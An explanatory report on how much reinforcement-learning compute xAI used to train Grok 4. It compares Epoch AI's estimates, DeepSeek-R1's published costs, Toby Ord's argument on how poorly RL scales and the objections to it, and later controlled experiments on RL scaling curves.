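# How much reinforcement-learning compute went into Grok 4, and what it showed about RL scaling

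## What reinforcement learning cost before Grok 4

Grok 4 is a large language model that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released in July 2025. At the launch, xAI showed a chart in which reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, used about as much computing as pretraining, the first stage. Pretraining had until then been by far the largest stage. Outside estimates for earlier models put reinforcement learning at between less than 0.01% and about 20% of the computing used for pretraining, though the top of that range later proved too high.

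### The two stages

A language model uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. In pretraining, the developer runs trillions of tokens through the model and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token a little more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens.

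The reinforcement-learning (RL) stage starts from the pretrained model and gives it problems to solve instead of text to imitate. Developers had used a little RL for years, mostly to make models polite and helpful. In 2024 they began to use it to teach long step-by-step reasoning, first in OpenAI's o1 and then in DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on V3. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the procedure in unusual detail for R1-Zero, a version trained only with RL after pretraining.

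Each training step begins with 32 questions, and the model writes 16 separate answers to each. Software then checks the answers: it compares the final result of a mathematics problem with the known one, or runs a piece of code against test cases. (A second, simpler reward goes to answers laid out in the required format.) Nobody grades the reasoning in between. Next comes a comparison within each group of 16. If r is the reward of an answer, its "advantage" is

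A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The step ends with an update to the parameters that makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, with a limit on how far one update can go. When all 16 answers are right, or all wrong, no answer differs from the mean, so the model learns nothing from the question. DeepSeek ran 10,400 such steps.

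### Counting the compute

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), such as multiplications or additions, used to train a model. The research group Epoch AI later estimated that all of Grok 4's training took about 5e26 FLOP (a 5 followed by 26 zeros).

Outsiders can estimate the compute of a training run at about 6 FLOP per parameter per training token. Running a token through the model takes 2 FLOP per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to change each parameter takes about 4 more. The estimate includes only the parameters used for each token, which in DeepSeek-V3 are 37 billion of the 671 billion total. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*, an early-2025 analysis by Ege Erdil, therefore multiplies 6 by 37 billion parameters by 14.8 trillion tokens and gets roughly 3e24 FLOP for pretraining.

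Chip time is a different measure. An H100-hour is one Nvidia H100 chip in use for one hour, however much computation it does. At its peak, an H100 performs about 1e15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 3.6e18 FLOP an hour, and about twice that on 8-bit numbers. No real job reaches this peak. The fraction a job reaches is its utilisation, which is typically 30 to 40% for large pretraining runs. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a variant of the H100 with slower links between chips, and Epoch AI calculated a utilisation of around 23% over about 2.66 million H800-hours.

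RL tends to do worse than that, because most of its time goes into generating answers. In pretraining the whole text already exists, so a chip can process thousands of tokens in parallel and use each parameter it fetches from memory for many calculations. When a model generates an answer, each token depends on the ones before it, so a 10,000-token answer takes 10,000 passes through the model, one after another. Generating many answers at once helps, because they can share the fetched parameters. But each answer also has its own stored record of everything written so far, which the chip must reread for every new token, so the arithmetic units sit idle while they wait for memory. DeepSeek-V3 is a partial exception, because its design shrinks that record in exchange for extra arithmetic. Answers also differ in length, and chips that have finished short ones may sit idle until the long ones are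 done.

Engineers who run reinforcement learning treat generating answers as the bottleneck. Nvidia's *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) reports that generation took up most of each training step, and that switching it to 8-bit arithmetic made it 1.8 times faster. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) describes guessing several tokens ahead to shorten the wait for the longest answers, and checking finished answers while others are still being generated. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used some chips to generate answers and others to update the model, and got more done per hour when the generating chips never stopped to wait for a full batch.

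Two stages can therefore take the same chip time and do very different amounts of arithmetic, so the RL share (RL compute divided by the compute of the whole final training, pretraining plus RL) depends on whether compute is measured in FLOP or chip time. Most published comparisons give the ratio of RL to pretraining instead. If that ratio is x, the share is x / (1 + x), so RL at 20% of pretraining has a share of 0.2 / 1.2, or about 17%, and RL equal to pretraining has a share of 50%. If the 17% is a share of FLOP and RL runs at a fifth of pretraining's utilisation, RL takes as long as pretraining on the same chips, and its share of chip time is 50%.

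### What outsiders had to go on by mid-2025

When OpenAI launched o3, the successor to o1, in April 2025, it showed a chart of scores on AIME, a hard American mathematics competition, against training compute. The final o3 used about 10 times as much compute as o1, but the presenters did not say which kind of training compute the chart measured. *How far can reasoning models scale?* (Epoch AI, May 2025) argued that it was almost certainly RL compute alone, because the earliest version of o1 on the chart had about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored around 25%, which would be very unlikely for a model with so little training in total. OpenAI's announcement (2025) supports this reading, as it describes retracing the scaling path of pretraining, "this time in RL", with another order of magnitude of training compute. Neither the chart nor the announcement gives an absolute number,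 so they don't show how much RL compute either model used.

The best stand-in for estimating o1's RL compute was DeepSeek-R1, which scored about as well as o1. Erdil estimated that R1's reasoning RL took 6e23 FLOP, or about $1 million of chip time and some 20% of the FLOP used in pretraining. Epoch AI cautioned that o1 was probably the larger model, so its RL would have taken more compute for the same number of tokens, and that OpenAI might have been either more or less efficient than DeepSeek.

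The figure for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra was much lower. Its RL stage took about 140,000 H100-hours, which Epoch AI converted to roughly 1.5e23 FLOP by assuming 30% utilisation of the 16-bit peak. That is under 1% of the 4e25 FLOP used to pretrain Llama 3.1 405B, the Meta model from which Nvidia derived Ultra. The conversion is rough, since generation ran in 8-bit arithmetic and nobody outside Nvidia knew the real utilisation, but only a large error would make RL compute substantial relative to pretraining.

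Epoch estimates that the RL share was lower still for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, at under 0.01% of pretraining FLOP. Strictly, that figure applies to Phi-4-reasoning-plus. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) describes Phi-4-reasoning as trained only by supervised fine-tuning, meaning training on worked examples, with a later RL stage producing Phi-4-reasoning-plus. That stage ran for 90 steps on 32 H100s, with 64 problems per step and 8 answers per problem, or about 46,000 answers in all. Assuming 10,000 tokens per answer, which is a guess, and 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the 14-billion-parameter model used about 4e19 FLOP in this stage.

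These two low figures are weaker evidence about o1 and o3 than they seem, because Nvidia and Microsoft could train on the output of stronger reasoning models, and a developer at the frontier had none to copy from. Before any RL, Nvidia fine-tuned its model on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft fine-tuned its model on answers from OpenAI's o3-mini. The two figures leave out the RL compute that went into DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini.

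The other clue came from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he wrote that spending on the RL stage was "small for all players", though he was presumably guessing at other companies' budgets. He added that going from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working quickly towards spending hundreds of millions and billions. It is unclear whether the two small sums described any real model. Epoch AI noted that, at DeepSeek's prices, hundreds of millions of dollars would buy on the order of 1e26 FLOP, about the scale of the largest training runs of the time, so Amodei evidently thought that nobody's RL stage was yet near that.

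### DeepSeek's own figures

Later in 2025, DeepSeek published what R1 cost, so the 20% figure can be tested. The cost table in the revised *DeepSeek-R1* paper lists 101,000 H800-hours for R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating fine-tuning data and 41,000 for R1 itself. The total is 147,000 hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour, excluding earlier experiments with a smaller model on other chips. The R1-Zero figure matches the paper's text, which describes running 512 chips for about 198 hours.

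Khatri and colleagues wrote that R1-Zero's RL used 100,000 H800-hours, "3.75% of its pre-training compute", and credited DeepSeek. *Predictable GRPO* (Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues, 2026) repeats the figure nearly verbatim. DeepSeek's cost table lists hours and dollars but no percentage. Dividing 100,000 by V3's 2.66 million pretraining hours does give almost exactly 3.75%, but that is a ratio of chip time, and most readers would take "compute" to mean FLOP. Counting all 147,000 hours, the chip-time ratio is about 5.5%.

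The 20% and the 3.75% measure different things, but they are not both right. Erdil estimated 6.1e23 FLOP for this stage, while 101,000 hours at the H800 peak speed he used allow at most 5.5e23.

The error came mostly from a guess about how many answers the model wrote at each step. The first version of the R1 paper did not give this number, so Erdil borrowed the settings of an earlier DeepSeek paper: 1,024 questions with 64 answers each, over 8,000 steps. He called this the biggest uncertainty in his calculation and thought the result might easily be too high by a factor of 2. The real settings were 32 questions with 16 answers each, over 10,400 steps. He had therefore assumed 524 million answers, about a hundred times the actual 5.3 million.

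With the real numbers, Erdil's formula gives only about 6e21 FLOP for the RL stage, or 0.2% of pretraining. This keeps his averages of 4,000 tokens per answer and 8 FLOP per parameter per token, since V3's design makes generation take more compute than the usual rule allows. Answers grew longer throughout training, so their average length may well have been higher, but doubling it would still leave RL well under 1%. The estimate also implies that the chips ran at 1 or 2% of their peak during the RL stage. Erdil had considered a utilisation of 5% and dismissed it as unrealistic. The calculation is rough, and DeepSeek may have done work that the formula leaves out, but it suggests that Erdil assumed too many answers and too little idle time for the chips, and that these errors partly cancelled in his cost estimate of $1 million, which was only about 3 times DeepSeek's $294,000.

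Outside estimates of compute are therefore much less reliable for RL than for pretraining, where compute can be calculated from the parameter and token counts, which developers of open models usually publish. An RL estimate also requires the number and length of the answers, and converting between FLOP and chip time requires a utilisation figure that hardly anyone reports. Erdil had a detailed paper to work from, but nothing comparable existed for o1 and o3. In the one case that can be checked, the outside estimate overstated RL compute, so the increase from the earlier models to parity with pretraining was, if anything, larger than people thought in July 2025.

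### Epoch's forecast of May 2025

Epoch AI based a forecast on this limited evidence. By its count, o3 was released four months after o1, and RL compute grew tenfold between them. If developers kept increasing RL compute tenfold every three to five months, starting near DeepSeek-R1's level, it would reach the frontier of total training compute by about 2026. Going from 6e23 to 1e26 FLOP is an increase of about 170 times, or a little over two tenfold steps, which would take 7 to 11 months at that rate.

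DeepSeek's figures later showed that the starting point was too high, but with growth this fast, the error makes little difference. Starting five times lower delays the crossing by two to three and a half months, and starting a hundred times lower delays it by six to ten. The crossing date depended more on the assumed pace of growth, which was based on a single pair of models from one company. Epoch itself listed reasons why the pace might not hold, including a shortage of suitably hard problems to train on and the cost of the experiments needed to find out which problems and rewards work.

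While RL was a small share of training compute, a developer could increase it tenfold with little effect on the total cost. Once RL used as much compute as the rest of training, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, which was then growing about 4x a year. By contrast, a tenfold increase every three to five months amounts to growth of at least 250x a year.

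## What xAI showed and what Epoch AI estimated

Epoch AI's forecast implied that RL would reach the frontier of training compute in about 2026. On 9 July 2025, two months after the forecast, xAI launched Grok 4 with a slide that depicted RL compute as already equal to pretraining compute.

### The launch chart

The slide compared training compute across generations of Grok. The pretraining bars for Grok 3 and Grok 4 were equally tall, and Grok 4 also had an RL bar of about the same height. The axis had no numbers, which Nathan Lambert pointed out in *xAI's Grok 4* (2025), advising readers not to take the plot as precise. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), wrote only that the chart was "suggesting" that RL compute had reached the level of pretraining.

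In its launch post, *Grok 4* (2025), xAI says it used Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 GPUs (chips such as the H100), to run RL "at pretraining scale". xAI reports that new infrastructure and algorithms made training 6 times as compute-efficient, and that it collected checkable problems from many domains besides mathematics and code. According to the post, the run used "over an order of magnitude more compute than had been used previously".

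These phrases are ambiguous, and the post doesn't clarify them. "At pretraining scale" could refer to FLOP, chip time or the number of chips. The sixfold gain could mean that each chip did more arithmetic per hour, that the model learned more from each operation, or both. If xAI counted that gain as part of its tenfold increase, the number of operations may have grown by a factor of as little as 10/6, or about 1.7.

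The tenfold increase also exists in several versions, which differ in what they compare:

- Elon Musk applied it to training as a whole. In an automatic transcript of the launch stream, Metacast's *Elon Musk’s Gives AI Updates!!!* (2025), he describes an increase of an order of magnitude from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and another to Grok 4, for "one hundred times more training" in all.
- Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder, compared xAI with its competitors. Buntz (2025), in *xAI releases Grok 4, claiming Ph.D.-level smarts across all fields*, reports his claim as 10 times more RL compute than any rival model.
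- Lambert read the slide as a comparison of Grok 4's RL with that of Grok 3's reasoning version. Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information likewise reported 10 times as much RL compute for Grok 4 as for Grok 3.

Musk's version is incompatible with the chart. If the pretraining compute of Grok 3 and Grok 4 is set at 1 each, Grok 4's total is 2. If Grok 4 also used ten times as much RL compute as Grok 3's reasoning version, that earlier model's total was 1.1, so total compute grew about 1.8 times. Musk's hundredfold figure is also inconsistent with outside estimates. Epoch AI put Grok 2 at 3e25 FLOP, and a hundred times that is 3e27, which is six times its later figure for Grok 4. The second factor of ten makes sense only as growth in RL compute. Another speaker on the stream said more or less this right after Musk: the growth from Grok 2 to Grok 3 was in pretraining, while the step to Grok 4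 put a lot of compute into reasoning and RL.

Ba's version may be true, but rivals had not published the figures that would let anyone check it.

Viewers assumed that the bars were drawn to scale, that their height represented FLOP, and that Grok 4 started from the same pretrained model as Grok 3. The last assumption is plausible because xAI charged the same price per token for both, but two different pretrained models would also have equal bars if they used the same amount of compute. Musk called Grok 4's base "version six of our foundation model", which doesn't settle whether it was the same as Grok 3's.

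### Epoch's estimate, line by line

Later in 2025 Epoch AI published *What did it take to train Grok 4?*, which estimates the resources used in the whole training effort. It starts from 246 million H100-hours, a figure Epoch based on what was known about Grok 3's training and on assumptions about how far xAI had scaled it up. Epoch then used four multiplications to estimate the energy.

| Step | Factor | Running total |
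|---|---|---|
| Maximum power of one H100, times 246 million hours | 0.7 kW | 172 GWh |
| Other hardware, such as network switches | × 2.03 | 350 GWh |
| Cooling and power conversion | × 1.2 | 420 GWh |
| Average draw as a fraction of the maximum | × 0.75 | 315 GWh |

Epoch estimates that training Grok 4 took 310 GWh of electricity. That is about as much as 31 wind turbines generate in a year, using Epoch's average of 10 GWh per turbine.

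Two of the factors are higher than the ones Epoch normally uses. *Estimation*, the documentation for Epoch AI's model database, sets the allowance for other hardware at 1.82, the ratio of a standard eight-chip Nvidia server's power to its chips' power. For cooling and power conversion it uses 1.08 in 2025, based on Google's data centres. With those factors, the same chip time would take about 254 GWh. Colossus may well have been less efficient than a Google data centre, and the difference of a fifth is small compared with the uncertainty about the chip time.

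Multiplying the four factors gives an average of about 1.28 kW per GPU, or 256 MW for 200,000 of them. The whole cluster would take 51 days to run 246 million H100-hours and would use 310 GWh. Half as many chips would draw 128 MW for 102 days and use the same amount of energy. Neither is likely to be the real schedule, because Grok 3's pretraining probably ran on about 100,000 chips, before xAI expanded the cluster.

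Epoch estimated the cost of the training run in two ways, and both gave $490 million. The first multiplies the chip time by a rental price of about $2 per H100-hour. The second treats xAI as the owner of the chips. It counts the run's share of their depreciation, the value they lose as better hardware appears, and adds electricity at between $0.08 and $0.20 per kWh. Electricity comes to roughly $40 million at a price in the middle of that range, and nearly all the rest is depreciation.

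Both methods take the number of H100-hours xAI used as given, so their agreement supports the estimated price per hour but not the number of hours. Epoch AI's range for the rental price is also narrow, at $1.90 to $2.20. Its estimate of OpenAI's spending used a range of $1.50 to $3, which would put Grok 4's cost between $370 million and $740 million, without accounting for uncertainty about the hours.

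Epoch used the same energy total to estimate water use at about 750 million litres and emissions at the equivalent of about 150,000 tons of CO2, assuming natural gas powered the cluster.

The $490 million is also far less than the full cost of developing the model, because it leaves out salaries, data collection and, above all, the compute used outside the final run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, say this compute goes to experiments at various scales, synthetic data and models that are never released. They estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that the final training of released models accounted for 9.6% of it. Their estimates for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai are 22.6% and 12.3%. If xAI's spending followed the same pattern, $490 million of final training would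 imply about $2 billion to $5 billion of research and development compute in total. This range is only illustrative, since the three percentages cover each company's released models over about a year, and xAI may have worked differently. Still, RL at a new scale presumably required many trial runs.

### Whether 5e26 FLOP fits parity

Epoch AI puts Grok 4's training compute at about 5e26 FLOP and in 2026 still described it as the largest known training run. Its write-up doesn't divide this total or the 246 million H100-hours between pretraining and RL. The FLOP figure may not include all of the RL. Epoch's database counts a model's total training compute, including any pretrained model it builds on, but records fine-tuning in a separate column. The copy of the database on DataHub also has a column for "post-training" compute, a term that covers RL.

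If Epoch's estimate of 5e26 FLOP covers all of Grok 4's training, it is too low to fit the most literal reading of xAI's chart, in which RL and pretraining used equal compute, measured in FLOP. Epoch estimated Grok 3 at 4.6e26 FLOP. If Grok 4 had the same pretraining compute and an equal amount of RL, its total would be about 9.2e26 FLOP, nearly twice Epoch's estimate.

There are several ways to divide a total of roughly the right size:

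| Reading | Pretraining (FLOP) | RL (FLOP) | RL share of FLOP | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's total split evenly | 2.5e26 | 2.5e26 | 50% | Arithmetic, not Epoch's claim |
| Equal chip time, RL at about 30% of pretraining's utilisation | 3e26 | 9e25 | 23% | Outside commentary |
| Equal chip time, RL at 20% of pretraining's utilisation | 3e26 | 6e25 | 17% | Outside commentary |
| Epoch's Grok 3 figure carried over, RL as the remainder | 4.6e26 | 4e25 | 8% | Arithmetic, not Epoch's claim |

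The even split keeps Epoch's total and the chart's proportions, but cuts pretraining to little more than half of Epoch's estimate for Grok 3. The last row keeps both of Epoch's totals but not parity. Even the highest confidence level in Epoch's database allows an error of a factor of 3 in either direction, so an estimate near 5e26 is consistent with a true value anywhere from 1.7e26 to 1.5e27. That range includes the 9.2e26 total implied by full FLOP parity. We can therefore infer almost nothing about RL compute from the remainder of 4e25, which is a small difference between two uncertain numbers.

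The two middle rows come from commentators who argued soon after the launch that the bars most likely stood for chip time. They assumed that pretraining used 100,000 H100s for three months at 40% utilisation, which gives about 3e26 FLOP. They gave RL the same chip time but assumed lower utilisation, by a factor of 3 to 4 in one version and 5 in the other. The factor of 5 comes from xAI's prices, which were $3 per million tokens that Grok 4 reads and $15 per million that it writes. Prices can hint at utilisation because a provider pays for chip time however much arithmetic the chip does, but the evidence is weak because prices also reflect profit margins and what customers will pay.

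Denain and Wu's assumptions support a gap of about this size but don't determine it exactly. To convert FLOP to money for MiniMax and Z.ai, they assume a utilisation of 15 to 35% for pretraining. For RL, they assume 5 to 20% in the main text but 1 to 10% in the appendix. At the logarithmic midpoints of these ranges, RL's utilisation is 2.3 times lower than pretraining's using the main text's figures and about 7 times lower using the appendix's. If RL and pretraining took equal chip time, RL's share of FLOP would then be 30% or 12%, respectively.

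Chip time is easier to reconcile with Epoch's FLOP total than with its estimate of hours. Pretraining of 3e26 FLOP at 40% utilisation takes about 210 million H100-hours. An equal amount for RL brings the total to 420 million, compared with Epoch's 246 million. Epoch's two totals are also somewhat hard to reconcile with each other. Dividing 5e26 FLOP by 246 million hours gives 2e18 FLOP per hour, or 56% of an H100's 16-bit peak. Large pretraining runs usually have lower utilisation than that, and a run with a lot of RL should have lower utilisation still.

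The most likely explanation is that xAI used 8-bit arithmetic, whose higher peak brings the average utilisation down to 28%. If xAI used it throughout, each stage took 123 million H100-hours, and RL ran at a third of pretraining's utilisation, then pretraining comes to 3.75e26 FLOP, at a plausible 42% of the peak, and RL to 1.25e26 FLOP, or 25% of the total. Epoch's totals are therefore consistent with equal chip time for the two stages, although they provide no evidence for it.

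On that reading, RL would also account for 50% of the cost, because cost is proportional to chip time. RL would have cost about $245 million, more than 800 times what DeepSeek's table lists for R1. That would make xAI one of the companies that Amodei had expected, six months earlier, to spend "hundreds of millions."

The size of Colossus is another reason to favour chip time. At a third to a quarter of pretraining's 40% utilisation, an H100 does about 3.6e17 to 4.8e17 FLOP an hour in 16-bit arithmetic, so an RL stage of 3e26 FLOP would need 630 to 830 million H100-hours. Between the launch of Grok 3 in mid-February and that of Grok 4, xAI could have got at most about 670 million H100-hours from 200,000 chips, and only if it had all of them from the first day and used them for nothing else. Matching Epoch's estimate of 4.6e26 FLOP for Grok 3 would take 960 million or more. Equal chip time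 needs only about 210 million, or about six weeks on the full cluster.

This doesn't rule out parity in FLOP. Eight-bit generation would relax the limit, and so would the sixfold efficiency gain if it meant more arithmetic per hour. xAI could also have begun the RL before February. But it would have had to run RL unusually efficiently, and the launch material gives no utilisation figure to show whether it did. Epoch warns that its FLOP and chip-time estimates are significantly uncertain and rely largely on public statements from xAI, "which are often vague".

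## Whether more reinforcement learning would pay

If RL took half of Grok 4's chip time, it cost xAI about $245 million. The launch post describes smooth performance gains during the run, so additional RL was apparently still improving the model at that scale. But outsiders can't calculate a rate of return from the finished model's scores alone, and xAI didn't publish the compute figures they would need.

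### What Grok 4's scores show

The most prominent score was on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of about 2,500 questions written by specialists in many fields. xAI reported 25.4% for Grok 4 without tools and 38.6% when the model could run code and search the internet. Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several copies of the model on a problem in parallel, reached 44.4% with tools, and 50.7% on the text-only questions.

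Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measured only 24%, but it tested a single copy without tools. xAI's own figure for that setup is 25.4%, which is nearly the same. The rest of the gap comes from tools and parallel copies. Both use more inference compute, the compute a finished model spends on answering, although xAI had also used RL to teach Grok 4 to use tools. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, xAI reported 15.9% for Grok 4, against about 8.6% for Claude Opus 4.

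We can't tell from these scores how much the extra RL compute contributed. Between Grok 3 and Grok 4, xAI changed the amount of RL, the training problems, the training software, the use of tools, and perhaps the pretrained model. Isolating the effect of RL compute would require comparing versions of one model that differ only in RL compute and write answers of the same length. OpenAI had published something close to that comparison for o1, and Toby Ord used it to estimate how much a model would gain from more RL.

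### Ord's estimate

OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 with two charts of its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, one against RL compute and the other against inference compute. OpenAI left the numbers off both compute axes, but Ord worked out that each is logarithmic and spans a factor of about 100. Over that range, accuracy rose from about 33% to 66% with more RL, and from about 20% to 80% with more inference.

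The RL line is therefore about half as steep as the inference line, so RL compute needs about twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain. A 10-fold increase in RL compute gives roughly the same gain as a √10-fold (about 3-fold) increase in inference compute, and a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute gives roughly the same gain as a 100-fold increase in inference compute.

The o3 launch chart fits this. Four tenfold increases in RL compute raised accuracy from about 26% to 88%, or about 15.5 points per tenfold increase, compared with 16.5 on the o1 chart. OpenAI's other charts show that o1 needs about 3 times as many tokens to match o3, which had about 10 times as much RL compute. Ord found the same threefold gap between o3 and GPT-5, but this is weaker support because he had no separate figure for GPT-5's RL compute.

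The price of a tenfold increase depends on how much RL the developer already does. In this table, pretraining costs 1 and stays fixed:

| RL before the increase | Total before | Total after | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.09 times |
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 2.00 | 1.8 times |
| 1 (parity) | 2 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 10 | 11 | 101 | 9.2 times |

Ord uses the first row to illustrate the step from o1 to o3, and calls the early gains effectively free. The third row corresponds to Grok 4's position on xAI's launch chart. If RL matched pretraining only in chip time and accounted for 25% of the total FLOP, a tenfold increase in RL would multiply total FLOP by 3.25 and cost by 5.5.

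A tenfold increase in RL can still be worth the money. A developer could get the same improvement by letting the model write answers 3 times as long, but each answer would then cost 3 times as much. At Grok 4's estimated $490 million, the tenfold increase in RL costs another $2.2 billion. Longer answers would add twice the original cost of running the model, so more RL is cheaper if that original cost exceeds $1.1 billion over the model's life. The next tenfold increase would cost about $22 billion, which raises the threshold to $11 billion. Parity makes RL expensive, but a company with enough customers might pay for one more tenfold increase, and perhaps two.

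Ord estimates that it would take about a million times more RL compute for RL alone to deliver a whole GPT generation's worth of progress, such as the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. That jump took about 100 times more pretraining compute. He takes 100 times more training compute to be worth roughly 1,000 times more inference compute, or three tenfold increases, citing a 2021 paper by Jones and work by Epoch AI. RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, so it needs six.

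Ord estimates that RL compute had already grown about a millionfold by October 2025, while total training cost had at most doubled. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another millionfold increase in RL would multiply the total by 500,000, which he rounds to a million. He estimates that this would take five years of the world's electricity production.

The estimate is fragile because it combines several rough conversions, and errors in the exponent compound. Jones studied programs that play the board game Hex, and the trade-off between training and inference may be quite different for language models. If 100 times more training had the same effect as only 100 times more inference, the estimate would fall from a million to 10,000. The slope for RL comes from mathematics scores over two to four tenfold increases, and Ord extends it over six more. He also assumes that the trend stays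 straight, although he describes it as presumably the middle of an S-curve.

### The objections

Readers who disagreed with Ord pointed out that xAI's chart has no numbers, so it shows little beyond an increase in RL. Others replied that his argument requires only rough parity between RL and pretraining compute, since nobody can afford a millionfold increase from anywhere near that level. They are right about the millionfold increase, but the cost of the next tenfold increase depends more on the starting point, as the table shows.

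The evidence also comes almost entirely from one company and one kind of test. Ord concedes that he knows of no RL training curves from OpenAI on other benchmarks, and that other companies keep theirs confidential. He argues that rival models perform about as well as OpenAI's, so their developers are probably not getting much more from RL. This argument is indirect, because a company could match OpenAI with a better pretrained model and worse RL, or the reverse.

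Accuracy eventually levels off as answers get longer, and critics argued that RL raises the level it reaches. If RL and inference were interchangeable, the pretrained version of Grok 4 should match the finished model when given a hundred times longer to think, which the critics found implausible. Ord replied that he largely agreed. In his view, the main benefit of RL is that it lets a model use much longer reasoning, about 30 times longer in one early example, and developers have to pay for that reasoning every time someone uses the model. He also conceded that a sentence in his conclusion about losing the ability to turn compute into intelligence came across more strongly than he had intended.

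Whether the benefit continues depends on what customers will pay. One critic expected the next thousandfold increase in RL to be worth at least as much as the last, because models that can finish longer tasks sell for higher prices. Ord doubted that consumers, many of whom pay about $20 a month, would pay more, though he thought it more plausible for some industrial uses such as coding.

The technical objection concerned Ord's explanation of why RL scales badly. He had linked the shallow slope to how little a model learns from RL, which provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining. A critic noted that a constant inefficiency, however large, shifts a line sideways on a logarithmic chart without making it flatter. The inefficiency has to grow during training to flatten the line.

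Ord accepted this, and the two agreed that longer answers were at least part of the cause. DeepSeek-R1's answers grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, from about 500 tokens to 9,000. When answers grow this way, each step takes more compute than the last, and total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many steps. That alone would halve the slope. Limiting the length of answers during training might partly solve the problem.

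The critic expected better problems to bring a second improvement. While RL was cheap, developers could increase compute more easily than they could collect good problems, but this should change as compute becomes the larger expense. He guessed that matching 100 times more pretraining would take 100^1.5 to 100^2 times more RL, or 1,000 to 10,000 times, while Ord estimated 100^3, or 1,000,000 times. Even 1,000 times more RL would multiply Grok 4's total cost by about 500, to some $245 billion, so Ord's conclusion that RL alone can't soon deliver another GPT generation holds even if his estimate is far too high.

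### What controlled experiments found

Khatri and colleagues ran the kind of experiment that the launch charts can't replace. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, on Nvidia's GB200 chips, training models with different RL methods and measuring how accuracy grew with compute. They tested each model on 1,000 mathematics problems held out from the training set, and fitted this curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

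Here C is the RL compute, R(C) is the fraction of answers that are right, and R₀ is that fraction before RL. A is the ceiling that R(C) approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose a model starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, with B = 1 and C_mid = 10,000 GPU-hours. It scores 23.6% at 1,000 hours, 40% at 10,000 hours, 56.4% at 100,000 hours and 59.6% at a million hours. The first two tenfold increases in compute add about 16 points each, and the third adds 3. Extending a straight line through the first three scores would give 73% at a million hours.

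The formula let the researchers predict long runs from shorter ones. For a model with 8 billion parameters, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and the run followed it closely up to 100,000. For a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, a fit to the first 16,000 hours stayed accurate up to 45,000. These extrapolations cover increases of 2 and 2.8 times, well short of the tenfold increases in Ord's argument. The longest run also used several hundred times less compute than Grok 4's RL stage, if that stage took half of Epoch AI's figure of 246 million H100-hours.

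On a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, these results are less favorable to RL than Ord's straight line, because past some point more compute brings almost no improvement. But Khatri and colleagues could raise the ceiling. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 52% to 61%. Larger batches of problems also raised it, as did letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000, though progress was slower at first. Some methods that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings, so a developer who picks a method from small trials can choose the wrong one.

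Llama 4 Scout also passed the 8-billion-parameter model's final score with a sixth of that model's RL compute. A better pretrained model can evidently greatly reduce the RL compute needed, which is an argument against putting the whole budget into either pretraining or RL. The benefit of longer answers supports Ord's view that RL's gains come partly from spending more on inference.

How a developer divides the compute also matters. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) spent about 120,000 H200-hours studying this in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They measured compute by the number of answers a model generates in training, which is problems per step times attempts per problem times steps. With few attempts per problem, accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off. With more attempts, it rose more slowly but for longer, so the best number of attempts grew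 with the budget.

That growth also stopped. On problems the model could already solve 30 to 60% of the time, 512 attempts per problem worked best at the largest compute budgets, and going as high as 2,048 brought no further gain. On problems it almost never solved, the best number was smaller, because many of the extra attempts went to problems that it kept failing and learned nothing from. The best number also depended on how many training problems there were. With 6,000, accuracy kept improving up to 512 attempts, while with 500 the best number was 256, and at 512 the model overfitted, getting better at the training problems and worse at new ones. Cheng and colleagues' findings therefore give some support to the critic who expected better results from more and better problems, because compute added without them runs into diminishing returns.

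### Progress in 2026

Ord thought a further tenfold increase in RL might bring one more jump beyond GPT-5, and that cheap RL scaling would then end. In the discussion, he added that he expected AI progress to slow, though this was not his main claim.

The Epoch Capabilities Index can be used to check whether progress slowed. It places models and tests on a single scale, using a statistical method set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), so it can compare models that never took the same tests. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score began rising nearly twice as fast around April 2024, roughly when reasoning models emerged, although o1 came five months later. In September 2026 Epoch AI put the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, and by November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable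 5.2 had raised the best score to 174. That is a gain of 20 points in a year or less, so progress did not slow.

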